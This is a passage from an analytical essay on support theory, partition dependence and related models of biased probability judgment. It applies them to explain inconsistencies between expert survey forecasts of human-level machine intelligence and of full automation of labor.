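Suppose a manager's evidence suggests a 40% chance that sales will beat their target, and λ is 0.5. If the form has only two categories, "above target" and "not above target", the manager gives "above" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 45%. If the form splits "above" into "slightly above" and "far above", it covers two of the three categories, and its total probability rises to 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.4, or about 53%.

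Support theory also predicts an increase when a category is split, but for a different reason. Under partition dependence, people assign a category more probability because it takes up more lines on the form, even if the new lines don't remind them of anything.

The formula can also produce totals above 100% when different people judge each outcome. A question about one outcome has two categories, "it happens" and "it doesn't", so every answer gets pulled towards 50%. For *m* mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, the answers add up to

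total = 1 + λ × (m/2 − 1)

With two outcomes, the total is always 100%, which fits the medical students' 99%. With four outcomes, the total is 1 + λ, so the physicians' 164% would require a λ of 0.64.

But this explanation doesn't fit the four outcomes individually. If λ is 0.64, the pull towards 50% contributes 32 percentage points to every answer, so no answer could be lower than 32%. The physicians gave 14% to dying in hospital and 26% to dying within a year of leaving it, so a single weight can't account for all four answers. They may have relied less on equal shares for outcomes whose rates they knew better, or partition dependence may be only part of the explanation.

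### Does partition dependence replicate?

*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four studies that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. The original studies used small groups of students. The researchers who repeated them registered their plan in advance and tested 603 American adults, more than four times as many people as in any of the original studies.

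The studies use questions that describe the same event but suggest different ways of dividing up the possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, so the ignorance prior is one in two. "Will the hottest day of next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, so the prior is one in seven. In the first of the original studies, 49% of participants who read the second kind of question gave exactly the equal share that the wording suggested, compared with 19% of those who read the first kind.

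Questions of the second kind might simply make any event seem less likely. Fox and Rottenstreich tested this by asking how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday. For this question, thinking of seven days suggests a higher prior (five in seven) than thinking of yes or no (one in two). The average judgment was 72% with the wording that suggested seven days and 61% with the other, so the wording can push judgments either way.

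In another of the original studies, participants had real evidence. They read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, who came across as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. Their median estimate of the probability that she would get an offer was 40% when the question used the yes-or-no wording and 23% when the wording suggested a whole class of applicants.

Ding and Feldman found partition dependence again in the questions about the weather, a sports league and the job applicant, though the effects were weaker than in the original studies. They found no consistent support for it when people judged whether IBM's shares would rise more than those of 29 other large companies, or when people chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM came first. The original choice question was about General Motors, and some participants were paid according to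 what they chose, while the replication paid everyone a fixed amount. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, but describe the effect as more dependent on context than they had expected.

These participants were not specialists, and the studies tested partition dependence rather than the unpacking effect. The evidence on specialists is mixed. Ding and Feldman cite work by Feng and colleagues in which experienced human resources professionals, like other people, chose a more varied set of job applicants when the applicants were grouped by a characteristic such as nationality or university, and varied their choices most on that characteristic. But in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found weaker partition dependence among people with more relevant experience. Both studies concern choices rather than probabilities,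 so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

### When money is at stake

Unlike people who answer a questionnaire, traders in a market lose money if they are wrong, and anyone who notices a bad price can profit from it. A market might therefore be expected to remove the bias even if most of its traders have it.

Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, tested for partition dependence in prediction markets, where people trade tickets that pay out if a given event happens. A ticket's price reflects how likely traders think the event is. The researchers used laboratory experiments and data from horse races and from markets in economic derivatives, whose payouts depend on economic statistics. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, they found partition dependence in all these settings, including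 among traders at major financial institutions and in nine years of racing data.

Partition dependence can persist in a market because it can distort individual prices while their total stays correct. When separate tickets cost more in total than they can pay out, as in the example with the stock's three ranges, a trader can sell the whole set for a sure profit. But if three tickets that should cost $60, $25 and $15 trade at $50, $28 and $22, both sets of prices add up to $100. A trader who spots the error has to risk money on being right about the probabilities, possibly for many rounds, before making a profit. Competition therefore corrects this kind of error more slowly than it corrects a faulty total.

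### From patients to AI milestones

The tasks in these studies differ from AI forecasts in several ways, and some of the differences limit what the results can explain.

In most of the studies, only one of the possible outcomes can happen. The farmer can't both die in hospital and live for ten years. But several AI milestones could be reached in the same decade, such as machines becoming able to do the work of surgeons and of truck drivers. A researcher can give each of ten occupations a 90% chance of being automatable by 2100 without contradiction, so a total far above 100% would not show subadditivity.

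The lack of exclusive outcomes also makes partition dependence an unlikely explanation for the gap between HLMI (machines can do every task) and FAOL (machines can do every occupation). A fixed-years question suggests two possibilities for either milestone, that it will be reached by then or that it won't, so both answers should be pulled towards 50%. If the pull is equally strong for each, it can shrink a gap between the answers but not create one.

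The 2016 medians show little sign of such a pull. If people had started at 50% and adjusted too little, their 20-year forecasts for FAOL and for the AI researcher's job should not have been so close to zero. Partition dependence could still contribute if the occupation questions led people to divide the possibilities in some other way, for example by thinking of each occupation as a separate obstacle. The survey results don't show whether they did.

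AI researchers also have less evidence to draw on than the specialists in these studies. A mechanic has seen many cars that wouldn't start, and even for the ten-year prognosis, a physician can look up how long earlier heart attack patients lived. Nobody has a record of how long it takes for every occupation to become automatable. The options traders did well with known odds and worse without them, which suggests that wording has more influence when people have no firm numbers. If so, the experiments may understate how easily wording can influence an AI forecast.

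The survey respondents are experts in only part of what the questions cover. They know how machine learning systems work, but a forecast about surgeons or retail salespeople also depends on what those jobs involve, and few AI researchers have done either job. For that part of the forecast, experiments with students may be as good a guide as experiments with mechanics and physicians.

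## When does listing parts fail to raise a probability?

According to support theory, listing a category's parts should raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged.

Listing parts can lower a judged probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, describe an earlier study in which students thought death from "a natural cause" more likely than death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Both descriptions cover the same deaths. Psychologists call it *implicit superadditivity* when the packed description, which lists no parts, gets the higher probability. Tversky and Koehler had found the opposite with a list that named heart disease and cancer. An obvious difference between the lists is that few people think of asthma or flu as a typical way to die.

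### Tarantulas and horses

To test whether the choice of examples matters, Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States questions like this one. Sarah is a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. How likely is it that she hates some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets?

One group judged the packed question. A second judged whether Sarah hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third judged the same question with "horses" in place of "tarantulas". Tarantulas are a typical example of a pet a child might hate, and horses are an atypical one. Two more groups judged the packed question after spending a minute memorising a list of words that included either "tarantulas" or "horses".

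| What students judged | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Packed category | 56.2% |
| Category with a typical part listed | 57.3% |
| Category with an atypical part listed | 44.6% |
| Packed category, after memorising a typical part | 55.1% |
| Packed category, after memorising an atypical part | 55.0% |

Listing typical parts made almost no difference to the average probability, while listing atypical parts lowered it by more than 11 percentage points. The averages cover only seven questions, because the researchers dropped an eighth in which students rated the supposedly atypical part as the more typical one. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) reports the same pattern.

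The memorised words had no effect, so having horses fresh in mind did not change the answer unless the question itself mentioned them. This counts against the idea that lists work only by reminding people of things, although the students may not have connected the memory task with the question about Sarah.

A student who reads about horses might also suspect that the experimenter means something unusual by "pets". To guard against this, every version of the question stated the alternative, "as opposed to loving all pets", which specifies what counts as a yes.

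Sloman and colleagues suggest that these results occur because people interpret categories narrowly. Someone who reads "pets" already thinks of a few typical ones, so listing a typical pet adds nothing. Listing an atypical pet can take the place of a typical one in the person's mind, and if the atypical pet has less support, the judged probability falls.

On this account, an atypical example with *more* support than the one it replaces should raise the probability. Suppose someone is estimating the probability that a randomly chosen person exercised yesterday. "Exercise" may make people think of running or the gym. Walking to the shops is less typical but much more common, so asking about "walking to the shops or some other exercise" could raise the estimate. Sloman and colleagues also tested this prediction, and their data supported it.

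### Adding evidence or averaging it

In support theory, each part a person considers can only add to the support for the whole. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average the parts' support instead.

In the house fire example, if a kitchen fire has a support of 40 and an electrical fault has 30, the sum is 70 and the average is 35. Adding a lightning strike with a support of 5 raises the sum to 75 but lowers the average to 25. A person who averages the supports will therefore find "an accident" less convincing after reading about lightning.

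Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people may add the support for the parts when they judge frequency, and average it when they judge how well something fits a description. They cite an experiment by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman. "Linda is a journalist" had more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the longer statement is true whenever the shorter one is. The effect didn't appear when people judged a randomly selected American, a question that encourages them to think about frequencies. A forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet is closer to the question about Linda, because there are no past cases to count.

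Averaging could explain how a whole gets less support than its part. But it would be a poor general theory, because it implies that almost any list with one weak member lowers a judgment, and some such lists don't.

### When two chances add up to less than 100%

Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found another exception in 1999, in questions with only two possible answers. Suppose one group judges the probability that the first of two lakes is deeper, another group judges the probability that the second is deeper, and neither group knows anything about the lakes. If each group gives an average of 40%, the two probabilities add up to only 80%, even though one of the lakes must be deeper.

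This is *superadditivity*, because the parts total less than the whole, which has a probability of 100%. The original formula of support theory rules it out by requiring two such judgments to add up to 100%.

The total can differ from 100% if people treat the hypothesis in the question differently from its alternative. A simple way to show this is to multiply the alternative's support by a weight *k*:

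P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + k × s(B))

If each lake has a support of 10 and *k* is 1.5, each judgment is 10 / (10 + 15), or 40%, and the total is 80%. If *k* is 0.8, each is about 56% and the total is 111%. A *k* above 1 might describe someone who finds no reason to believe the statement they are judging and forgets that there is just as little reason to believe its rival. Psychologists have since found totals both above and below 100%, and a revised version of support theory that allows for this asymmetry predicted them better than the original did.

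The drawback of an adjustable weight is that the theory rules out less. Binary complementarity was one of support theory's few firm predictions, and it holds in many experiments.

### Too much detail

Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, ran six studies and found that adding detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. Their evidence suggests that a detailed description is harder to take in, and that people take that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. A list may therefore raise the judged probability by drawing attention to possibilities that deserve more weight, but it also makes the event sound more complicated, which can lower the probability.

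In *Making probability judgments of future product failures* (2012), consumers who imagined reasons why a product might fail thought failure more likely than consumers who imagined none. But as the number of imagined reasons grew, estimates rose and then fell.

Karmarkar and Kupor found a larger drop when they listed each part with its probability. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes the original experiments. In one, participants read that everyone has a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some read that one kind of flea was responsible for all 58%. Others read that seven kinds were responsible for 8%, 10% and so on, adding up to 58%. People who saw the seven small numbers rated infection as less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor found this effect in all 13 of their experiments and proposed that small numbers prompt people to think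 of the outcome as unlikely.

Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that much of the effect came from a small group who gave extremely low answers. Some of these people may have averaged the seven probabilities, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them. In a new experiment with the fleas, participants who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answers showed no effect.

Three further experiments, each with about 400 people, support the same conclusion. The effect was 0.70 standard deviations when participants had no help. It was 0.23 in the experiment that added a pie chart, and it disappeared in the one where participants first solved a similar addition problem.

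Arithmetic can't fully explain the effect, though. Participants read about 21 ways a vitamin deficiency harms the immune system, which together affect 96% of people. The effect was 1.39 standard deviations without a pie chart and 0.87 with one. The question never stated the total, and most of these participants didn't know it.

Because the experimenters supplied the probabilities, these results provide little evidence about lists without numbers. They may be more relevant to a forecaster who writes down a small probability for each of several ways an event could happen and then has to combine them.

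### Similar and varied examples

Two lists can also differ in how much of the category they cover. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked Italians how likely it was that a randomly chosen Italian businessman would travel to a European city in the next month. One version mentioned "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". The other replaced Budapest and Prague with Marseilles and Helsinki. The researchers had used ratings from a separate group of students to match the cities in pairs, so that the lists were about equally typical and equally likely as destinations.

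Across 12 questions of this kind, 131 participants gave an average of 54% when the examples were varied and 49% when they were similar. A smaller pilot study found nearly the same difference, with estimates for the packed question falling in between. So a list of similar examples may lower a judgment that a varied list would raise, even if the individual examples are equally good.

Perhaps people who see three eastern cities think the question is only about Eastern Europe. A separate experiment found some misreading of this kind, but in only three of the 12 questions, and the effect was about as large in the other nine.

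To rule out ambiguity more firmly, the researchers described a lottery with tickets numbered from 1 to 100, in which one person holds every ticket above 50 and so has exactly a 50% chance of winning. Yet 297 participants rated winning as more probable when the question mentioned tickets 57, 74 and 89 (an average of 3.98 on a six-point scale) than when it mentioned 70, 72 and 74 (3.68).

Hadjichristidis and colleagues expected varied examples to raise probabilities by bringing more of the category to mind. In an experiment with 494 people, those who had seen varied examples named members from slightly more subcategories (3.0 compared with 2.8), but this didn't account for their higher probabilities. The effect of varied examples on probability is modest, and its cause is unknown.

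### Random error

All these explanations assume that a description changes what people think about. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) explains many of the same errors without that assumption. In their model, people follow the laws of probability but make random mistakes when they consult their memory.

Suppose someone remembers *m* cases, of which *T* are examples of A. Without mistakes, they would judge the probability of A to be P = T/m. But they misread each case with a chance *d*, counting an example of A as something else or the reverse. On average, they correctly count (1 − d) × T of the examples and wrongly count d × (m − T) of the other cases. Dividing by *m* gives the average estimate:

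average estimate = (1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

If 10 out of 100 cases are examples of A and *d* is 0.1, the person on average counts 9 of the 10 examples and wrongly adds 9 of the other 90 cases, giving an average estimate of 18%. If 90 of the cases are examples, the average estimate is 82%. Random mistakes don't cancel out because more of them occur in whichever group is larger, the examples or the non-examples, so estimates move towards 50%.

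Now divide A into *n* mutually exclusive parts and have people judge each one separately. The true probabilities of the parts add up to P, but every separate judgment adds its own *d*:

sum of the parts = (1 − 2d) × P + n × d

The whole, judged once, gets only one *d*. Subtracting its average estimate leaves

excess = n × d − d = (n − 1) × d

With three parts at 10% each and a *d* of 0.1, the average estimate is 18% for each part, or 54% in total, and 34% for the whole. The excess is 20 percentage points, or 2 × 0.1. Subadditivity appears even though nobody has forgotten a possibility or paid it too little attention. If two outcomes cover every possibility, their average estimates add up to (1 − 2*d*) + 2*d*, or exactly 100%, as binary complementarity requires.

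The model makes another prediction that support theory doesn't. For any two events, the probability of A plus the probability of B equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A or B". Each side contains two judgments, so each side includes an error of 2*d*, and the errors should cancel. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's averages came very close to this rule, even though the separate judgments were biased. They also tested combinations in which one *d* should remain, and found about the same excess each time. If people used unrelated rules of thumb for the four judgments, there would be no reason to expect their errors to cancel.

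Random error explains some of the earlier results less well. For a question about whether one outcome will happen, the formula gives the same averages as the pull towards equal shares, with λ equal to 2d, so it fits the physicians' four prognoses for the farmer just as badly. It also fails to explain totals below 100% for two complementary outcomes.

Lists are a more basic problem for the model. "Pets" and "horses or some other types of pets" refer to the same remembered cases. If people misread those cases equally often under both descriptions, the average estimate is the same for both, so the model can't explain why listing atypical examples lowers an estimate or why some lists raise one.

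Nor can equal error reverse the order of two averages. If a whole has a true probability of W and its part has V, the difference between their average estimates is

(1 − 2d) × (W − V)

The whole includes the part, so W is at least as large as V. If people read a case correctly more often than not, *d* is below 0.5 and the difference can't be negative. Noise brings the averages closer together but leaves the whole's average at least as high as the part's.

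An individual answer can still give a part a higher probability than the whole. A few misread cases are enough to cause this when the part is almost as probable as the whole. When the two are equally probable, it should happen up to half the time, which Costello and Watts give as the model's upper limit. In a well-known version of the Linda problem, more than 80% of people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Costello and Watts argue that features of that task inflated the figure, and cite better-controlled experiments with rates between 10% and 50%.

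Tversky and Kahneman first ran the Linda problem with two separate groups. One ranked a list of statements that included "bank teller", and the other ranked the same list with "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" in its place. The longer description ranked higher on average. Random errors of equal size can't produce this in a large enough sample, nor can they produce the reversed order in the AI surveys, which also compare separate groups.

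The guarantee no longer holds if the error rate *d* differs between descriptions. Suppose a whole has a true probability of 10% and a *d* of 0.05, while one of its parts has a true probability of 8% and a *d* of 0.1. The average estimate is then 14% for the whole and 16.4% for the part, so the part is wrongly rated as more likely. Costello and Watts mention that error rates could differ in this way, but one would need a reason to expect a higher rate for the part.

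### Sampling with a prior

The *Bayesian sampler* of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater leads to nearly the same formula through a different derivation. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), which compares language models' errors with people's, describes both theories. In the Bayesian sampler, a person calls a limited number of cases to mind and combines them with a *prior*, their expectation about the probability before looking at any cases.

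Suppose the person thinks of eight cases and none is an example of A. It would be rash to conclude that A is impossible. A cautious person might act as if they had also seen one imaginary case of A and one of its absence, and answer 1/10. More generally, with *N* real cases, *S* examples of A among them, and β imaginary cases on each side, the estimate is

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

On average, S is N × P. Substituting this into the formula, with *d* = β / (N + 2β), gives (1 − 2d) × P + d again. All the earlier algebra still holds, including the excess of (n − 1) × d and the preserved order. Only the interpretation changes, because *d* now measures caution with a small sample rather than the rate of mistakes in Costello and Watts's model.

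This interpretation suggests why *d* might vary. With one imaginary case on each side, a person who thinks of 18 cases has a *d* of 0.05, and one who thinks of only eight has a *d* of 0.1. In the last example, these values made the part seem more probable than the whole. If a detailed description makes cases harder to think of, people will rely more on their prior, and a rare event will seem more probable than it should.

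Researchers could try to distinguish the two models by asking people the same question many times. In Costello and Watts's model, a person checks every remembered case, so the answers vary by the same amount for all events. In the Bayesian sampler, they vary most for events with a probability near 50%. This test wouldn't be decisive, because the answers of a noisy reasoner who checked only a sample of memories would also vary most near 50%.

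### Where a search starts

In its simple form, neither kind of sampling depends on which examples a question mentions. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, built a model in which the examples matter because people start thinking from them.

In this model, people consider hypotheses one at a time, moving from each to a similar one, and judge a category's probability by how often they land inside it. They always accept a move to a more probable hypothesis but only sometimes accept a move to a less probable one. When they reject a move, they count the current hypothesis again. Statisticians use the same procedure, known as *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, when there are too many possibilities to check one by one. With enough steps it gives the right answer, but people stop early, so their starting point still affects their estimate.

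Take a simplified house fire with five possible causes, arranged so that neighbours are similar:

| Cause | Type | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen fire | Accident | 50% |
| Candle | Accident | 5% |
| Child playing with matches | Accident | 5% |
| Vandal | Arson | 20% |
| Insurance fraud | Arson | 20% |

At each step, the investigator considers the cause above or below the current one, with equal chances. If that cause is less probable than the current one, the chance of moving to it is its probability divided by the current cause's. At either end of the table there is only one neighbour, so half the time the investigator does not move.

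If the question mentions a kitchen fire, the search starts at a very probable cause. The investigator considers a candle half the time and switches to it in one in ten of those cases, so the next thought is another kitchen fire 95% of the time. On average, nearly 100% of the next three thoughts are accidents.

An atypical example can start the search at the edge of the category, where later thoughts easily fall outside it. If the question mentions a child playing with matches, for example, the next thought is equally likely to be a candle or a vandal. Over three thoughts, only about 50% are accidents, although the true probability is 60%.

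The model of Dasgupta and colleagues thus explains why some lists raise a probability judgment and others lower it. They tested it in four experiments and produced both effects in the same kind of task by changing how typical the listed examples were. The model also predicts stronger effects when people think of fewer hypotheses, for instance because they are in a hurry or have something else to remember, but the experiments only partly confirmed this.

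The example can also reproduce the finding that listing typical parts makes no difference. If the word "accident" already makes the investigator think of a kitchen fire, the search starts in the same place with or without the list. If the search instead starts at a random cause, chosen in proportion to its true probability, the average answer is 60%, and mentioning a kitchen fire raises it.

The starting point can make a part seem more probable than the whole. If the question is only about a kitchen fire and the search starts there, about 93% of the next three thoughts are kitchen fires, compared with 60% for "an accident" after a random start. Equal random error could not produce this. But the result depends on the random start, and disappears if "an accident" also makes people think of a kitchen fire first. Like support theory, the model needs an extra assumption about what each description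 brings to mind.

### What decides the direction

A list is most likely to raise a probability when it names something that people tend to forget but find convincing once they see it. Rottenstreich and Tversky asked how likely it was that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict. The median answer was higher when they rephrased this as "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". Few people think of a hung jury unprompted, but everyone can see that it might happen. Rottenstreich and Tversky expected a list to raise the probability in three cases, and it did in two, including this one.

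Listing alternatives can change a judgment even when people have not forgotten them. In *Generating Support* (Eva and Brooks, 1999), medical and technology students judged several explanations for a case from their own field. Naming more alternatives lowered the probability they gave the main explanation, and plausible alternatives lowered it more than implausible ones. If lists worked only by reminding people, plausible alternatives should have had the smaller effect, because students were more likely to have thought of them already. Eva and Brooks suggest that a plausible alternative makes it seem that there are many more like it.

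Even the implausible alternatives lowered the probability of the main explanation, which seems to conflict with the results for asthma and horses. The question format may explain the difference. The students rated each explanation separately, so even a weak one received some probability. In the question about Sarah, horses and all other pets shared a single rating, which a weak example could lower. But format can't explain every exception, since Dasgupta and colleagues list a *dud alternative effect*, in which implausible alternatives make the main hypothesis seem more likely.

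The effect of a list within a single question therefore depends mainly on how its examples compare with the ones people would have thought of anyway. Examples with more support should raise the probability, and those with less should lower it. Typical examples tend to change little, and a long list of them may lower the probability slightly by making the event sound complicated. Researchers can estimate typicality and support in advance by having a separate group rate the examples, as Hadjichristidis and colleagues did with the European cities. Without such ratings, researchers would find it hard to predict a rise or fall, even if they could easily explain it afterwards.

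## What does the theory predict for a milestone that needs every task?

Support theory is about disjunctions, whose parts are joined by "or", but the AI milestones are conjunctions, whose parts are joined by "and". High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) requires them to do every occupation.

The theory still applies, because anyone who judges the milestone also has to judge its negation. That negation is a disjunction, since it is true if machines still can't do surgery in 2050, or AI research, or any other single task.

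### Naming the obstacles

Suppose a researcher is estimating the probability that machines will be able to do every job within 20 years. The focal hypothesis is "all done" and the alternative is "not yet", so

P(all done) = s(all done) / (s(all done) + s(not yet))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "all done" has a support of 10 and the bare phrase "not yet" has 30. The researcher answers 25%. The researcher then thinks about surgeons, AI researchers and judges in turn, and in each case finds some reason why machines might still fall short. If this raises the support for "not yet" to 90, the answer drops to 10%, although the evidence about AI hasn't changed. The probability should fall at other horizons too, so it would reach 50% at a later date.

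*Support Theory* makes two basic predictions, one of which is that unpacking the alternative lowers the probability of the focal hypothesis. Koehler and colleagues tested this in another of their experiments with college majors. One group of 151 students judged the probability that Greg, an imaginary student, majored in economics "rather than another social science". Another 31 students made the same judgment with the three rival majors named. The researchers repeated this for each major, for a second imaginary student, and with different amounts of information. In all six comparisons, the total for the four majors was lower when the rivals were named. The largest drop was from 188% to 153%, and the smallest was from 168% to 159%.

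A bare "not yet" should get too little support if, as Koehler and colleagues suggest, people form a composite picture of a packed alternative that keeps the features its members share and loses those that belong to only one. If one of several other suspects is left-handed, "someone else did it" doesn't make anyone think of a left-handed person, so evidence that the culprit is left-handed adds no support to it. "Some task that machines can't do" is similarly hard to picture clearly. The clumsiness of robot hands is a reason to doubt that machines will soon perform surgery, but a researcher may not count it against "every task" without first thinking of a task that needs good hands.

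Naming one obstacle can also bring others to mind. *Supplement to “Framing Contingencies”*, by the economists Ahn and Ergin (2009), gives the example of a doctor who forgets laminotomies (a kind of back operation) when listing surgeries, but remembers them when asked about spinal surgeries. Similarly, a question about surgeons might make a researcher think of dentists and nurses.

The HLMI question never mentions "not yet", but respondents may still consider it. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, argues that people asked for a numerical probability are less likely to ignore the alternative, because they have to divide a 100-point scale between two hypotheses. His argument fits the fixed-years format, in which respondents give probabilities, better than the fixed-probabilities format, in which they give years.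 Even then, respondents can consider "not yet" without going through the possibilities it contains.

### Listing parts of the wrong hypothesis

Support theory predicts that listing occupations makes a milestone that needs all of them, such as FAOL, seem less likely and so later. The surveys fit this prediction, since the FAOL questionnaire goes through several occupations, the HLMI questionnaire doesn't, and FAOL got a date about seventy years later. This result would count against support theory only if the theory predicted that lists make every kind of event seem more likely.

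Each occupation is a condition for the milestone rather than a way for it to happen. Automating all work requires automating truck driving, for example, along with every other job. A list of ways would be something like "through larger versions of today's models, through a new kind of algorithm, through AI systems that improve themselves, or in some other way". These are alternatives, so support theory predicts that listing them would make the milestone seem more likely and bring its date forward. A question that listed obstacles instead should get a later date. Neither the HLMI question nor the FAOL question lists any ways for the milestone to happen.

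Adding conditions to a milestone can also make it seem more likely. This is the conjunction fallacy, which support theory's formulas don't cover. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), most people who read a description of Bill as unimaginative and good at mathematics ranked "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby" as more probable than "Bill plays jazz for a hobby".

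Naming occupations could do the same for FAOL by making a vague idea concrete. But the later date suggests that respondents mostly saw surgery and AI research as possible causes of delay.

### Obstacles that overlap

Support theory's inequalities apply to mutually exclusive parts, but several obstacles to automation can exist at once. In 2050, for example, machines may be unable to do either surgery or AI research, perhaps for the same reason.

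The probabilities of the obstacles therefore don't have to add up to the probability of "not yet". The 2016 medians for 20 years ahead imply a 25% chance that machines still can't replace truck drivers, 40% for retail salespeople, 80% for surgeons and 99% for AI researchers. These add up to 244% without being inconsistent.

The correct limits are looser. Suppose there are *n* occupations, and machines can do the first by a given year with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and so on. Then

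max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(machines can do all n) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

The limit on the right is the usual maximum for a conjunction, which is the chance of its least likely part. The limit on the left comes from the worst case, in which no two failures happen together, so the chance of at least one failure is the sum of the separate chances. If machines have a 95%, a 90% and a 98% chance of mastering three occupations, the chances of failure are 5%, 10% and 2%. These add up to 17%, so the chance of mastering all three is at least 83%. It is at most 90%, the lowest of the three chances of success.

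The lower limit soon becomes uninformative when harder occupations are included. The 2016 medians for 50 years ahead are 95% for truck drivers, 91.5% for salespeople, 50% for surgeons and 10% for AI researchers. The chances that each occupation will not be automated by then add up to more than 100%, so the lower limit for all four is zero. The upper limit is 10%, and if the four were independent, the answer would be about 4%. The occupation that respondents expected to be among the last had a median of 3.5%, which becomes the new upper limit. The occupations group's median for FAOL was 3%, which is within the limits at this horizon.

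One way to apply support theory strictly is to put the occupations in order and divide "not yet" into mutually exclusive parts: machines can't drive trucks; they can drive trucks but can't do surgery; they can do both but can't do AI research; and so on. Nobody has asked researchers to judge hypotheses like these, and few people would find them natural.

Without such a division, adding up support for the obstacles counts some reasons more than once. Clumsy robot hands would delay the automation of surgery, cooking and electrical work, but they are only one reason for "not yet". A respondent who notices this should raise the support for "not yet" by less than the sum of the support for each obstacle.

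Overlap makes the predicted effect smaller but doesn't reverse it. Even if the obstacles overlap completely, "not yet" must be at least as probable as the most probable obstacle. A coherent forecaster who had forgotten about surgeons would also give a later date after remembering them. The direction of the gap therefore fits both support theory and ordinary forgetting followed by correction.

### When a whole gets less than one of its parts

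The comparison between HLMI and AI researchers is stranger. For 20 years ahead, the median answer was a 10% chance of HLMI and a 1% chance that machines could do the work of an AI researcher. These answers imply a 90% chance (odds of 9 to 1) that at least one task will still be beyond machines, but a 99% chance (99 to 1) that AI research will be. The first probability should be at least as high as the second, because AI research is one of the tasks.

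This looks like subadditivity, since a broad description got too little weight, but it is a breach of monotonicity. Ahn and Ergin define the two properties separately, and support can have either without the other. Suppose a category has two exclusive parts, with supports of 30 and 20. Subadditivity allows the whole at most 50, and monotonicity requires at least 30:

| Support for the whole | Consistent with subadditivity? | Consistent with monotonicity? |
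|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Yes |
| 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | Yes | No |

The AI surveys contain breaches of monotonicity but do not test subadditivity, because the obstacles overlap and no respondent judged a set of mutually exclusive obstacles. This affects how much of the inconsistency can be credited to support theory, which predicts subadditivity but only permits breaches of monotonicity.

Explaining the breach also requires an assumption about what comes to people's minds. Ahn and Ergin write that such breaches suggest people overlook an especially likely or salient part unless someone mentions it. The 2016 medians fit this fairly well. At 20 years, truck drivers (75%), salespeople (60%) and surgeons (20%) all got a higher probability than HLMI, as they should. Only the hardest jobs got a lower one. Perhaps people asked about HLMI considered some obstacles but not the worst ones.

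AI research may also be a special case for these respondents because it is their own job. They know its difficulties in far more detail than those of surgery, so naming it probably brings a lot of evidence to mind. A survey of surgeons might find the same breach with surgery.

Experiments have produced similar reversals between separate groups. Tversky and Kahneman asked 52 people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they expected in four pages of a novel, and asked 53 others about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, so the second estimate should have been at least as large. But it's much easier to search one's memory for words ending in "ing". When other students had a minute to write down such words, they averaged 6.4 ending in "ing" and 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter.

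"What will machines still be unable to do in 20 years?" is like the question about the letter "n", because it covers more but gives people few cues for recalling examples. "Will they be able to do an AI researcher's job?" is like the question about "ing". The analogy isn't perfect, because the students could have checked their answers against words they already knew, while nobody can look up future obstacles.

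Another possibility is that forecasters averaged the likelihoods of the separate tasks. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found in two studies that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than A or B alone. The errors looked as if people were averaging the two likelihoods, and they weren't caused by misreading "A or B" as "A or B, but not both". Someone who averaged easy and hard tasks would give "some task is still not automated" a lower probability than "AI research is still not automated", which is what happened.

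But averaging doesn't explain the answers of the occupations group. At 20 years, their median for FAOL implies a 99.99% chance that some occupation is still not automated, while the average for the four named obstacles is only 61%. They seem to have based their answers on the hardest job, since their medians for FAOL are close to those for the occupation among the last to be automated, at 90 and 100 years for an even chance. That's a good method for a conjunction whose obstacles overlap heavily. So if averaging explains the HLMI answers, thinking through the occupations one by one must have stopped this group from averaging.

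The inconsistency could also come from the support for the focal hypothesis. "Machines that can do everything" is a familiar idea with a long history in science fiction and AI, and it may have more support than "machines that can do AI research", even though it requires more. We can't distinguish this from neglect of the obstacles using the medians, because a probability depends only on the ratio of support for the hypothesis to support for its alternative.

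### How large would the effect have to be?

Odds are the natural unit for measuring the gap, because in support theory the odds of "not yet" are simply

s(not yet) / s(all done)

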